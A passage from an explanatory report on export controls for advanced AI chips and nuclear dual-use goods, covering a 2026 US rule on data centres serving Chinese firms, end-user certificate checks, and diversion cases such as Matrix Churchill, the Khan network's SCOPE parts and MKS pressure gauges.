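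The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The new limit is also well below the 10 megawatts in the 2025 guidance. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them use about one megawatt before cooling. But the guidance concerned the size of a whole site, while the new limit applies only to what covered companies can use.

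Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centres", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a single whole, and a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. If the sites work as one pool, their total of 12,665,600 exceeds the threshold and the supplier of further chips needs a licence. If they run separately, neither site exceeds it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies. Separation would make it harder to train one large model across the sites, but it would matter less for many small jobs that don't need a common pool.

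BIS applies another test, which has no minimum size, to smaller data centres. It now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to include a covered company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing power. The examples below involve a country that can otherwise receive chips freely, such as Japan, and a supplier that knows about the rental.

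| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 (75%) | 4,749,600 | Yes, under the 50 per cent test |
| 2,000 | 900 (45%) | 14,248,800 | Yes, under the 12 million threshold |
| 2,000 at each of two separate sites | 400 at each (20%) | 6,332,800 at each | No |
| 2,000 at each of two linked sites | 400 at each (20%) | 12,665,600 together | Yes, under the 12 million threshold |

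The Straits Times reported shortly before the rule came out that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to cap their Chinese business at 49 per cent of the services they offer. A partner at that cap would probably pass the 50 per cent test, but a large one could still be far above 12 million TPP.

### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that plan to buy more American chips, but weaker for those that have all they need.

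The duty is also poorly defined. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition these licences would lift or define "significant", although the word seems to refer to the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. In practice, according to Legal 500, an operator may apply in good time and still have no answer when the period ends.

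### Licences for five countries, and the Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies whatever the buyer plans to do. BIS imposed it because these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (rule quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). When judging applications, BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

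A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need this licence, provided the supplier reports the shipment to BIS each month. The report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exception does not apply to the data-centre control. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier will need a licence under section 744.24 if the company rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

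The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it to a more favoured group of countries but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for approved recipients. These include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). BIS also approved the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42 for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval.

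The November rule keeps this arrangement. Most other buyers in the Emirates need a licence, and BIS will review their applications with a presumption of approval. The data-centre control also applies in the Emirates, even to approved recipients, so an Emirati data centre gets no special permission to serve Chinese customers.

### Objections and replies

Lawyers' most basic objection is that BIS may lack the power to regulate a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing that Congress has not passed, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed new legislation. In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument seems strong for new shipments, because catch-all clauses have always restricted exports according to their end use. It is less convincing for chips delivered years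 ago whose owner merely accepts a new customer. BIS's regulations give it some support, because they already define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, but BIS had not previously treated renting as such a transfer.

Companies also object that BIS has changed the rules for past deals. BIS maintains that the 2023 control "has never been limited only" to shipments whose recipient or end user was a covered company, and that any company that violated it should disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and the companies seem to have the stronger argument. BIS had told cloud providers that computing power was outside its regulations. Its May 2025 policy statement also concentrated on models for weapons and military intelligence, a strange emphasis if a Chinese company's commercial use of most of a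 data centre had already created a licence requirement.

Data-centre operators may not have the information that suppliers must now obtain. Colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling for other firms' servers, may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. Many have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, as the analyst Royce Tan says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). BIS's presumption of knowledge gives operators a reason to rewrite their contracts, because those that can't answer suppliers' questions will struggle to buy chips. This puts the burden on the party best able to question clients, but it may also cut off honest operators whose clients won't share the information.

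Malaysia's government has said it will comply, although the cost could be considerable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower, assuming six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, argued that large Western cloud companies dominate the sector and mainly use the capacity themselves. If he is right, the exception for American-headquartered firms should reduce the effect. His account is hard to reconcile with the industry's estimate that half of capacity serves the Chinese market, and the trade ministry does not yet have the customer data to settle the question.

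Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, an opposition member of parliament, objected on other grounds, asking whether Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could oblige it to join American sanctions on China, Malaysia's largest trading partner. The trade ministry had earlier said Malaysia would need to act only on matters of shared concern, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

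Johari's main complaint is about how the work is divided. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he wants the United States, as the producer of the chips, to vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intend to import them. The new licence applications and monthly reports should give BIS much of that information for future shipments, but the rule's published terms do not commit BIS to passing the names on. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import, but does not expect to bring its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027.

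## Obtaining and testing an end-user certificate

Vetting the buyer of a controlled item usually has to start with what the buyer says about itself. An end-user certificate puts these claims in writing before the goods leave, so the exporter and the licensing officer have something specific to check.

### What the buyer signs

The NSG's guidelines, as published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), set a minimum for transfers of nuclear-related dual-use items. Before authorising a transfer, a government should obtain a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it will be, and an assurance that neither the item nor any replica will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. Replicas matter because a buyer with one machine may be able to copy it. If the item is going to a country that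 does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain an assurance that nobody will send it on to a third country without the supplier's consent.

Suppliers may add their own conditions. National forms usually identify everyone in the transaction and state the quantity, and some require the buyer to accept inspections. A recent national example, written for sellers of AI chips and servers, is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS suggests that sellers ask for:

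- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale, and a copy of its business licence if it is new to the seller
- the items and their control-list numbers
- what the customer will do with them, such as use them, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out computing power
- the end user's name and address, if the customer is not the end user, and the addresses for delivery and installation
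- the location of the headquarters of the customer and end user, or of their ultimate parent companies
- a promise to follow American export rules and to pass them on to later buyers
- a dated signature, with the signatory's name, title, telephone number and email address.

A company that rents out computing power should also attest that it does not give parties headquartered in China, or in other arms-embargoed countries, access to the chips for training AI models. This attestation is broader than BIS's policy statement of the same month, which was limited to weapons and military-intelligence uses. The list omits the number of chips and consent to an inspection, which BIS covers elsewhere in the guidance. Sellers may keep using their existing forms.

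A certificate's weight depends partly on who signs it. A private declaration comes from the buyer alone, and if it is false, the exporting government may be able to do little to a foreign firm beyond cutting off its supplies. A government-issued certificate is signed by a ministry in the buyer's country, so a breach becomes a matter between governments. According to the NSG's account of itself, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, suppliers should authorise transfers of trigger-list items "only upon formal government assurances". For dual-use goods the group accepts the end user's own statement, probably because there is too much ordinary trade to involve a foreign ministry in every sale. A ministry's signature also offers little assurance if its government is running the weapons programme, as Iraq's was.

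The importing country's authorities issue a delivery verification after the goods arrive. It is good evidence that nobody diverted the goods on the way, but it comes too late for the licensing decision and can't show what happens to them afterwards. Malaysia would struggle to provide one for AI chips because it does not license their import.

### Comparing the certificate with other evidence

The checker first has to establish that the signatory exists and has authority to commit the buyer. Finding the company in a public register and calling it on an independently listed number is safer than using the number on the form. If a ministry appears to have issued the certificate, the exporting country's embassy can ask the ministry to confirm it. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises sellers to look for simple errors, such as a telephone number from a country other than the supposed end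 user's.

The same guidance lists eleven red flags for sales of AI chips. Several concern the buyer's identity, such as a home address on an order too large for personal use, a lawyer's office or virtual office given as the end user's premises, or an address that matches or resembles that of a party on an American restricted list. Others are a company with almost no online presence, or one whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in its own language. A front company with a real office and a real director could still pass all these checks.

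Under two of the flags, BIS tells sellers to look more closely at a customer that received no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or that has received many more since. Both patterns fit a firm created to evade the controls. But demand for AI computing grew very quickly in the same years, so they also fit much of the legitimate industry, and neither is strong evidence on its own.

The checker next considers whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer, as with the pressure gauge. An AI server can do almost any large computing job, so the checker learns little from the stated use and has to rely more on the buyer's line of business. BIS therefore warns about freight forwarders, mail centres and non-electronics retailers that appear as the final recipients of large orders.

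Other red flags include a seller being unable to find out where the servers will be installed or where the customer's parent company is based, a purchaser with an address in a country to which exports need a licence, and a cloud company that won't confirm that its users are based outside China.

Payment is useful evidence because it leaves records with banks as well as with the buyer. If somebody other than the named buyer pays, the seller needs to know why. The explanation may be innocent, since parent companies, leasing firms and lenders all pay for equipment that others use. In Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, an Nvidia spokesperson describes the company's servers as "financeable assets" that help startups raise capital. A seller learns more by asking whether the payer controls where the machines go than by noting that a third party paid.

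Finally, the seller can ask to visit the site. BIS recommends that sellers get a written attestation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. They should then confirm it with a visit or an independent auditor. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them, and to cooperate with in-person inspections. An honest buyer may refuse a visit because of confidentiality agreements with its own clients, so a refusal is a reason to ask for other evidence before shipping.

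Nvidia and Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, often leave the inspections to local salespeople. These salespeople have an incentive to sell, and reporting an empty building may lose their company an order.

### How many servers a site can power

The quantity check is easier for AI servers than for most goods because they need so much electricity. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. Suppose a buyer orders 2,000 of them for a data centre with a 5-megawatt supply. The servers alone could draw about 20 megawatts (2,000 × 10.2 kilowatts). If cooling and other equipment bring the total to 1.3 times the servers' draw, the site would need about 26 megawatts.

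Each server then accounts for 10.2 × 1.3 = 13.26 kilowatts, so a 5-megawatt site can run about 377 of them, leaving more than 1,600 without power. The shortfall doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the servers averaged only 8 kilowatts and the overhead were 10 per cent, the site could run about 568, still under a third of the order. The assumptions would matter more for an order of 450 servers, which falls between the two estimates.

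Such a mismatch proves that the buyer cannot run all the servers at the named site with its present supply, but not that any of them are going to China. The buyer may have other sites, be waiting for a new building or intend to resell some of the servers lawfully. BIS treats it as a red flag if a data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.

Sellers and officials disagree about how much a seller should infer. OBON, a Bangkok company, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, supposedly for AI infrastructure in Thailand, and US prosecutors allege that conspirators diverted servers to China. According to Engadget's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country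 is "an opportunity for America", not a red flag.

Firms can reasonably order ahead of capacity, since chips and buildings both take time to obtain. But a firm that expects 20 more megawatts next year should be able to produce a lease, a contract with an electricity supplier or a construction schedule. The seller could also deliver the servers in batches as power becomes available, which would cost an honest buyer little because servers earn nothing until they are running. Ordering ahead is a less persuasive explanation for an order as large as OBON's. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new one of 100 megawatts should have been easy to find.

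Passing the test does not show who will use the chips. On the assumptions above, a site at the 10-megawatt level where the Bureau of Industry and Security advises extra scrutiny could run about 750 servers, or 6,000 chips. The concern with a small site is therefore that the servers may not go there, and with a large site it is who the customers are.

### Matrix Churchill and the Scott Inquiry

These tests work only if someone wants to know the real end use. In the late 1980s, the British government licensed machine tools for Iraq based on a stated civil use, although its own intelligence suggested they were going to weapons factories. The exporter was Matrix Churchill, an old manufacturer in the English Midlands that an Iraqi-controlled company bought in 1987, according to HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996).

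On 30 November 1987 an intelligence report went to the Department of Trade and Industry, which issued export licences. According to the report, Iraq intended to use the machinery it was buying to make munitions (Foster, 1993, *Iraq inquiry to question role of security service*). The report named two factories and gave annual production targets for one of them, Nassr, including 150,000 shells of a single type. The department approved Matrix Churchill's licences two days later. Tony Steadman, who had run the licensing unit, later testified that he had not seen the report when the licences were approved. It had gone to a central document section that he visited every two or three weeks.

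Steadman also said that, because of the report, the department told machine tool firms to confine future orders to peaceful uses. In January 1988 the trade minister, Alan Clark, met the manufacturers' association. Nearly five years later, he accepted in court that the manufacturers may well have left believing they did not need to state the true use on a licence application. If so, they had learned that the department wanted applications worded in a particular way.

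In December 1988 Lord Trefgarne, then a defence minister, received a briefing that mentioned Matrix Churchill lathes worth £16.5 million. According to the briefing, intelligence sources expected Iraq to make shells and missiles with them. The briefing is described in extracts from the Scott report in The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers*. By May 1989 three junior ministers had agreed to relax the policy on defence-related exports to Iraq without publicising the change. Clark had argued that the existing restrictions were increasingly hard to justify to British firms.

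Customs officers began investigating in 1990 after West German authorities warned that Iraq was using the company's machines for military purposes. In February 1991 they charged three of its directors with export offences over two contracts. One, for tools to make shell fuses, had come through the Chilean firm Industrias Cardoen. The other, for tools to make rocket parts, came directly from Nassr, the factory named in the 1987 intelligence report. An official who compared the buyer's name with that report would have had good reason to doubt that the tools were for civil use. The trial collapsed after Clark's evidence, and on 9 November 1992 the judge directed the jury to acquit all three men.

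The government then asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. His 1996 report recommended a comprehensive review of export licensing, according to *Emergency Reform* (Harwood, 1997). It also found that ministers approved the export of lathes to Iraq knowing that they would be used to make shells, one of the findings listed in *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996). Scott found that Steadman and another trade official had left the 1987 intelligence out of their witness statements. He also described strong evidence that the company's executives had made apparently deliberate false statements about what the machines were for.

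HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996) quotes Scott's conclusion that William Waldegrave, then at the Foreign Office, would not have agreed to the licences "had he known the true state of intelligence" on the machines' intended use. Waldegrave was a Treasury minister by 1996, and his department chose the quotations, but this one is a clear finding in his favour. Some of those who approved the sales knew what the machines were for, but at least one did not receive intelligence that the government already held. A more detailed certificate would not have helped in either case, because the government had better evidence than the buyer's statement and did not act on it.

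## Recognising front companies in nuclear trade

Nassr, the Iraqi weapons factory, ordered from Matrix Churchill under its own name, a name British intelligence already knew. A weapons programme can avoid recognition by ordering through a front company. The end-user certificate may then accurately describe the firm that signed it, so the checker has to work out whether that firm has any reason to buy the goods.

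### Signs in an order

Many front companies look like ordinary trading firms, which have no use of their own for a vacuum pump or a pressure gauge. Most trading firms are honest. They handle customs paperwork, offer credit and combine small orders for factories that seldom buy abroad. Searching the company register often doesn't reveal which firms are fronts. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, looked up ten Malaysian companies linked to Iranian procurement in leaked American diplomatic cables, and found that seven were legally registered.

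The delivery address is often in a third country, sometimes in a free port or free trade zone, where firms can store, repack and forward goods without bringing them into the country's customs area. According to Salisbury, national laws typically require fewer licences for such transshipment than for goods that enter the customs area, so officials in the third country may never examine the sale.

Payment may come from a person or country not named in the order, though this can have an innocent explanation, as it can with leased servers. A weapons programme may also split its purchases among several suppliers, so that each sees a modest order for something harmless. No single supplier can detect this. A licensing office might if all the applications reach the same country, but otherwise several governments have to share information.

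Each of these signs is weak evidence because it is common in ordinary trade. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 orders come from front companies, and 8 of those 10 have a third-country delivery address, but so do 5 per cent of honest orders. A screener who stopped every order with such an address would stop about 508, of which 500 would be honest. If three signs each had these frequencies and occurred independently, all three would appear together in about five front-company orders and one honest one. In practice the signs are not independent. An honest trader in Dubai is also likely to use a free zone and to have customers who pay from abroad, so a screener who counts these as separate pieces of evidence will suspect too many firms.

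### SCOPE, Dubai and the BBC China

In 1997 Libyan officials asked A. Q. Khan for centrifuges, according to the Malaysian police's published account of their investigation (Inspector General of Police, 2004). Khan brought an associate to the meeting, B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family firm dealt in computers. Much of the account rests on what Tahir told the police. Salisbury, drawing on David Albright's history of the network, puts the Libyan order at 5,000 centrifuges at first and 10,000 later.

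In 2001 Tahir offered a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a contract for what he said were oil and gas components. SCOPE was a real manufacturer, not a front company, and had a factory at Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. The police concluded that Tahir had deceived its managers. On Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE took on a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, who imported and installed machine tools and worked there full-time from April 2002.

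SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of uncontrolled grades of aluminium from a German firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Its records list 14 types of component, which it sent to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all addressed to a firm there called Aryash Trading Company. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time.

On 4 October 2003 the authorities examined a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held aluminium parts in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The police inventory adds up to 25,442 pieces, including 2,208 casings and the same number of molecular pumps. If each centrifuge needed one casing, the cargo would have supplied about 2,200 machines, less than a quarter of Libya's order.

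The factory staff had the best chance of noticing something. They saw Tinner take back his drawings whenever a component was finished, and many said he also erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, which is plausible in precision engineering, and nobody became suspicious. He left in October 2003, after the parts had gone, reportedly taking the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. It would have been more useful for SCOPE to ask at the start which oil company wanted the parts, since the buyer was a Dubai trading firm that would not be drilling wells itself.

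The shipping papers contained another clue. A packing list dated 1 August 2002 was addressed to one Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the consignment sent to another, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. A freight forwarder or customs officer who saw both sets of papers could have questioned the discrepancy.

Inspecting the parts would probably not have helped. After the seizure, the police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear specialists, who found it hard to confirm that they were centrifuge parts because other industries could use similar pieces. Malaysian customs officers would have had even less information, because the papers gave Dubai as the destination. Officials in Dubai had more, because they could see precision parts from Malaysia leaving for Libya.

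The police found that SCOPE had broken no law. Their case seems sound under domestic law, because Malaysia's atomic energy act did not control centrifuge parts. They also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not control these parts, but this is hard to reconcile with the treaty's rule on specially designed nuclear equipment, which appears to cover parts made to centrifuge drawings. In June 2008, a Malaysian official said that the recommendation was to release Tahir from detention. According to the Taipei Times (2008), the official did not say whether investigators had found him innocent.

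### Pressure gauges licensed to the wrong customers

MKS Instruments, a company in Massachusetts, makes pressure transducers, gauges that turn pressure into an electrical signal. They have many commercial uses, and a centrifuge plant needs them to regulate the pressure of uranium gas. The models in this case were on the American control list, so MKS needed a licence to send them to China even for a harmless use.

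In May 2012 American agents arrested Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS's Shanghai office, while he was on a business trip to Massachusetts. Prosecutors alleged that since 2007 he and others had sent thousands of gauges to unauthorised users in China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China*, 2012). They allegedly shipped some under licences issued for genuine MKS customers and then delivered them to somebody else, and obtained licences for others in the name of a front company.

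Citing the affidavit supporting the charge, Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) reports that the genuine customers' licences had unused quantities and that an alleged front company, Shanghai Racy System Integration, received gauges worth $4.5 million. Hu later pleaded guilty. The court convicted him of conspiracy on 24 July 2014 and sentenced him to 34 months in prison, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges*.

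It is unclear whether Hu's customers were dangerous. Clif Burns, the export lawyer who writes the blog, pointed out that, with one odd exception, the affidavit did not allege that the government would have refused licences for the real users. In emails, Hu suggested that some wanted only a few gauges and that licensing was too slow and expensive for such small orders. If so, part of the scheme was a way to avoid paperwork. But BIS still lost track of thousands of gauges, which it controlled because centrifuges need them.

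MKS's headquarters, which was not a target of the investigation, was vulnerable because it depended on its Shanghai office for information about Chinese buyers. If headquarters asks a sales manager to confirm an end user he has invented, he will confirm it. Someone outside the sales office could have exposed the diversion by telephoning the genuine customers, asking how many gauges they had received, and comparing the answers with their licences.

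BIS could also have questioned the amounts. Gauges in the Iranian case described next cost roughly $1,500 to $1,800 each. At that price, $4.5 million would buy 2,500 to 3,000 gauges. A firm that builds systems for other companies might need that many, but it should be able to name the systems and the companies.

### MKS gauges for Iran's enrichment programme

Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, obtained gauges from the same Shanghai office and sent them to Iran. *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2014) summarises the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that since 2005 Cheng had sold thousands of Chinese-made parts to an Iranian importer, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili. Jamili also worked for Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that had supplied vacuum equipment to two enrichment plants.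 In February 2009 Jamili began asking for better gauges than Cheng had been supplying, and Eyvaz specified an MKS model by number.

The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* explains how the licences were obtained. An employee in MKS's Shanghai office set up two shell companies to act as end users. Other employees there named real Chinese companies as the customers on internal purchase orders, and headquarters unwittingly copied the false information into its licence applications. Cheng claimed to represent a Hong Kong trading firm.

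When the gauges reached China, Cheng inspected them in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed their serial numbers, according to *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). An investigator who finds a gauge in Iran cannot easily match it to the sale and the licence without a serial number. Cheng then sent the gauges to Tehran in small batches.

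He pleaded guilty to six counts in December 2015 and admitted causing the export of 185 gauges in 2009. At his sentencing in January 2016, prosecutors put the total for 2009 to 2011 at 1,185. The judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*). RFE/RL's *Jailed Man Complains U.S. Freed Iranian Co-Defendant In Swap Deal* reports that the United States had agreed a week earlier to drop the charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange. Jamili never stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations about his role.

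Cheng appealed, partly because Hu had received a much shorter sentence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld Cheng's nine-year sentence in *US v. Cheng* (2017). It described Hu as involved in the same scheme but noted that he had exported nothing to Iran and had not known that gauges were going there. The overlap between the two prosecutions shows the danger of excusing a false end user because the real one seems harmless. Employees in the office that used other firms' licences to supply small Chinese customers also supplied an enrichment programme.

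Checking names against restricted-party lists would have caught little at the time. Cheng sent the gauges to Eyvaz or Jamili. The European Union did not restrict Eyvaz until 2011, and the MKS orders ran from April 2009 to January 2011. The United States had listed the final user, Kalaye Electric, in 2007, but Jamili gave Cheng that name privately. An air freight company or a customs officer in Shanghai could have noticed American gauges with no serial numbers going to Tehran, although Chinese officials had no duty to enforce American licence conditions.

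MKS headquarters could have contacted the Chinese companies on the purchase orders, as in Hu's case. It also had a public warning in photographs of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, taken during a visit by President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, which show many MKS gauges attached to the centrifuge cascades. The photographs don't show who supplied the gauges or when, but they were a good reason to re-examine sales to countries from which Iran was known to buy.

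### How investigators find diversions

Foreign governments played a large part in starting the investigations whose origins are known. Five weeks after the seizure at Taranto, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 gave the Malaysian police the names of Tahir and SCOPE, which suggests that intelligence rather than a routine customs search had led to the ship. A warning from West German authorities set off the Matrix Churchill investigation. American prosecutors described the MKS scheme in detail when they announced the cases, but did not disclose what had first drawn attention to it.

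The SCOPE logo on the boxes also helped investigators identify the factory, even though Tahir had sent the shipment through Dubai to hide where the parts came from. The investigators were lucky, and they could see the logo only because someone had already opened the containers.

Sellers may stop more front companies than court cases suggest. The orders they turn down seldom lead to a prosecution, so the cases can't show how often a suspicious seller blocks a purchase.

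In a 2015 report, Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, examined a larger sample of 122 known cases of Iranian procurement. According to Salisbury, 38 were in China, 13 in the United Arab Emirates, 6 in the United States, 5 in Austria and 4 in Spain. Three were in Malaysia and two more in Malaysia and Singapore together.

These figures cover only detected cases, and detection rates differ because some countries investigate more thoroughly or attract more attention from foreign intelligence agencies. If investigators had found half of the cases in China but only a tenth of those in the Emirates, for example, the true numbers would be 76 and 130, and the ranking would be reversed. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Careless networks are also overrepresented, since careful ones are harder to find.

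The Khan network shows how much investigators can miss even after a major success. Almost a year after the BBC China seizure, South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found a steel processing system for Libya's enrichment plant, packed in 11 freight containers. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the system was designed to serve 1,000 centrifuges and belonged to a previously undetected branch of the network. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's consignment aboard the BBC China had reached Libya untouched, and that he had sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. He is the only source for both claims, but the South African find makes them believable.

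### Supplier outreach and bank screening

One response has been to tell suppliers what weapons programmes are trying to buy. Such outreach is meant for people like SCOPE's staff, who handled centrifuge parts every day without knowing what a centrifuge looked like. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Science and International Security, identifies several points at which somebody could stop a purchase, from a buyer's first contact with a supplier to the licence application, customs check and payment. It recommends more outreach and closer cooperation between government and industry.

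Outreach is less effective when an employee is part of the scheme, as at MKS. The company already knew its pressure gauges were sensitive and was applying for licences, so briefing headquarters on their uses would not have revealed that the customers were false. It needed a way to check buyers that did not depend on the people making the sales.

Banks can sometimes see a connection that a seller cannot, such as a trading firm receiving money from a sanctioned country just before it pays for a shipment. In 2009, according to Salisbury, American officials travelled to Kuala Lumpur to warn banks that North Korean arms companies held Malaysian accounts. A bank can search for names after such a warning, but otherwise it has to judge the payment itself. The payment may be for a machine part that sounds ordinary, and the bank has much less technical knowledge than the seller.

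Buyers can also avoid banks. Tahir told police that in 1994 or 1995 he arranged to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran, and that the Iranian buyer paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Albright and colleagues describe newer methods, including indirect payment routes and virtual payments, and consider progress on proliferation finance difficult.

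### Malaysia's law and the routes that remained

Iranian buyers appear to have used Malaysia as a stopover because a supplier was less likely to question an order from there than one from Tehran. Malaysia also largely lacked controls on transshipment, which made it an ideal choice, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Under pressure from the United States and others, Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering. The Act's catch-all section later became the basis for Malaysia's permits on AI chips.

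The act closed the legal gap that the SCOPE investigation had exposed. Had it been in force earlier, it might not have stopped the shipments, because SCOPE believed it was making oil and gas parts and Malaysia's own specialists later struggled to identify them. Someone would still have had to connect ordinary-looking aluminium parts with Tahir or Libya.

It is hard to show that the law reduced diversion. Malaysia's small share of Project Alpha's cases is encouraging, but that count combines cases from before and after the act, so it can't measure a change. Salisbury argues that a country's level of development and the personal connections of those involved often matter as much to these networks as weak regulation. SCOPE fits his argument, since Tahir needed a capable machine shop and already had permanent residency in Malaysia, and a trade law changes neither of those things. Salisbury also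 cites a Reuters report from February 2017, nearly seven years after the act, on United Nations findings that a North Korean spy agency was running an arms operation out of Malaysia. That operation traded in military goods but relied on the same kind of local company.

Buyers who leave one country have many others to choose from. The Institute for Science and International Security scores 200 countries and territories on their trade controls. In the 2019/2020 edition, 150 received less than half of the available points, and about 120 had no general export controls. The scores depend on the institute's choice of criteria. A country with few laws may also have few useful suppliers or shipping links, but a front company needs only one workable route.

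China's 38 cases sometimes indicate where procurement moved, but they do not prove that stricter laws elsewhere pushed it there. Cheng was allegedly selling to Jamili by 2005, five years before the Malaysian act. The route through China has lasted, at least for military goods. In 2023 American prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with using front companies to obtain American dual-use items for Iranian military bodies. All four were still fugitives when *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (Victoria Cheng, 2024) described the charges.

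Some nuclear programmes have tried to make controlled items themselves. In a chapter on states copying pressure transducers, Albright and colleagues explain that a country may buy a few finished transducers to learn how to build them, then import less sensitive components. They believe export controls have slowed and complicated procurement, giving diplomacy more time. This is plausible, since a programme that could buy transducers freely would have little reason to copy them. But a front company that once had to explain an order for controlled transducers may then need to order only electronic parts that no control list covers.

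## Tracing AI chips sent to China through third countries

American prosecutors say AI chip smugglers used front companies and false end users, much like the traders who obtained pressure gauges for Iran. But many of the chip buyers were in the United States. A sale from Alabama to Florida is not an export, so nobody applies to BIS for a licence. If the buyer then declared a shipment to Malaysia, customs officers saw a destination that generally required no licence until November 2026. Investigators have therefore relied heavily on records made for other purposes, such as bank transfers, packing lists and company registrations. The US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, by GZERO Media's count.

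### Buyers inside the United States

Prosecutors allege that two of the four defendants in a smuggling case controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, and used it to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China, according to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025). They say that despite its name, the company never took part in a property transaction. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly took 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement disrupted two more, which allegedly contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

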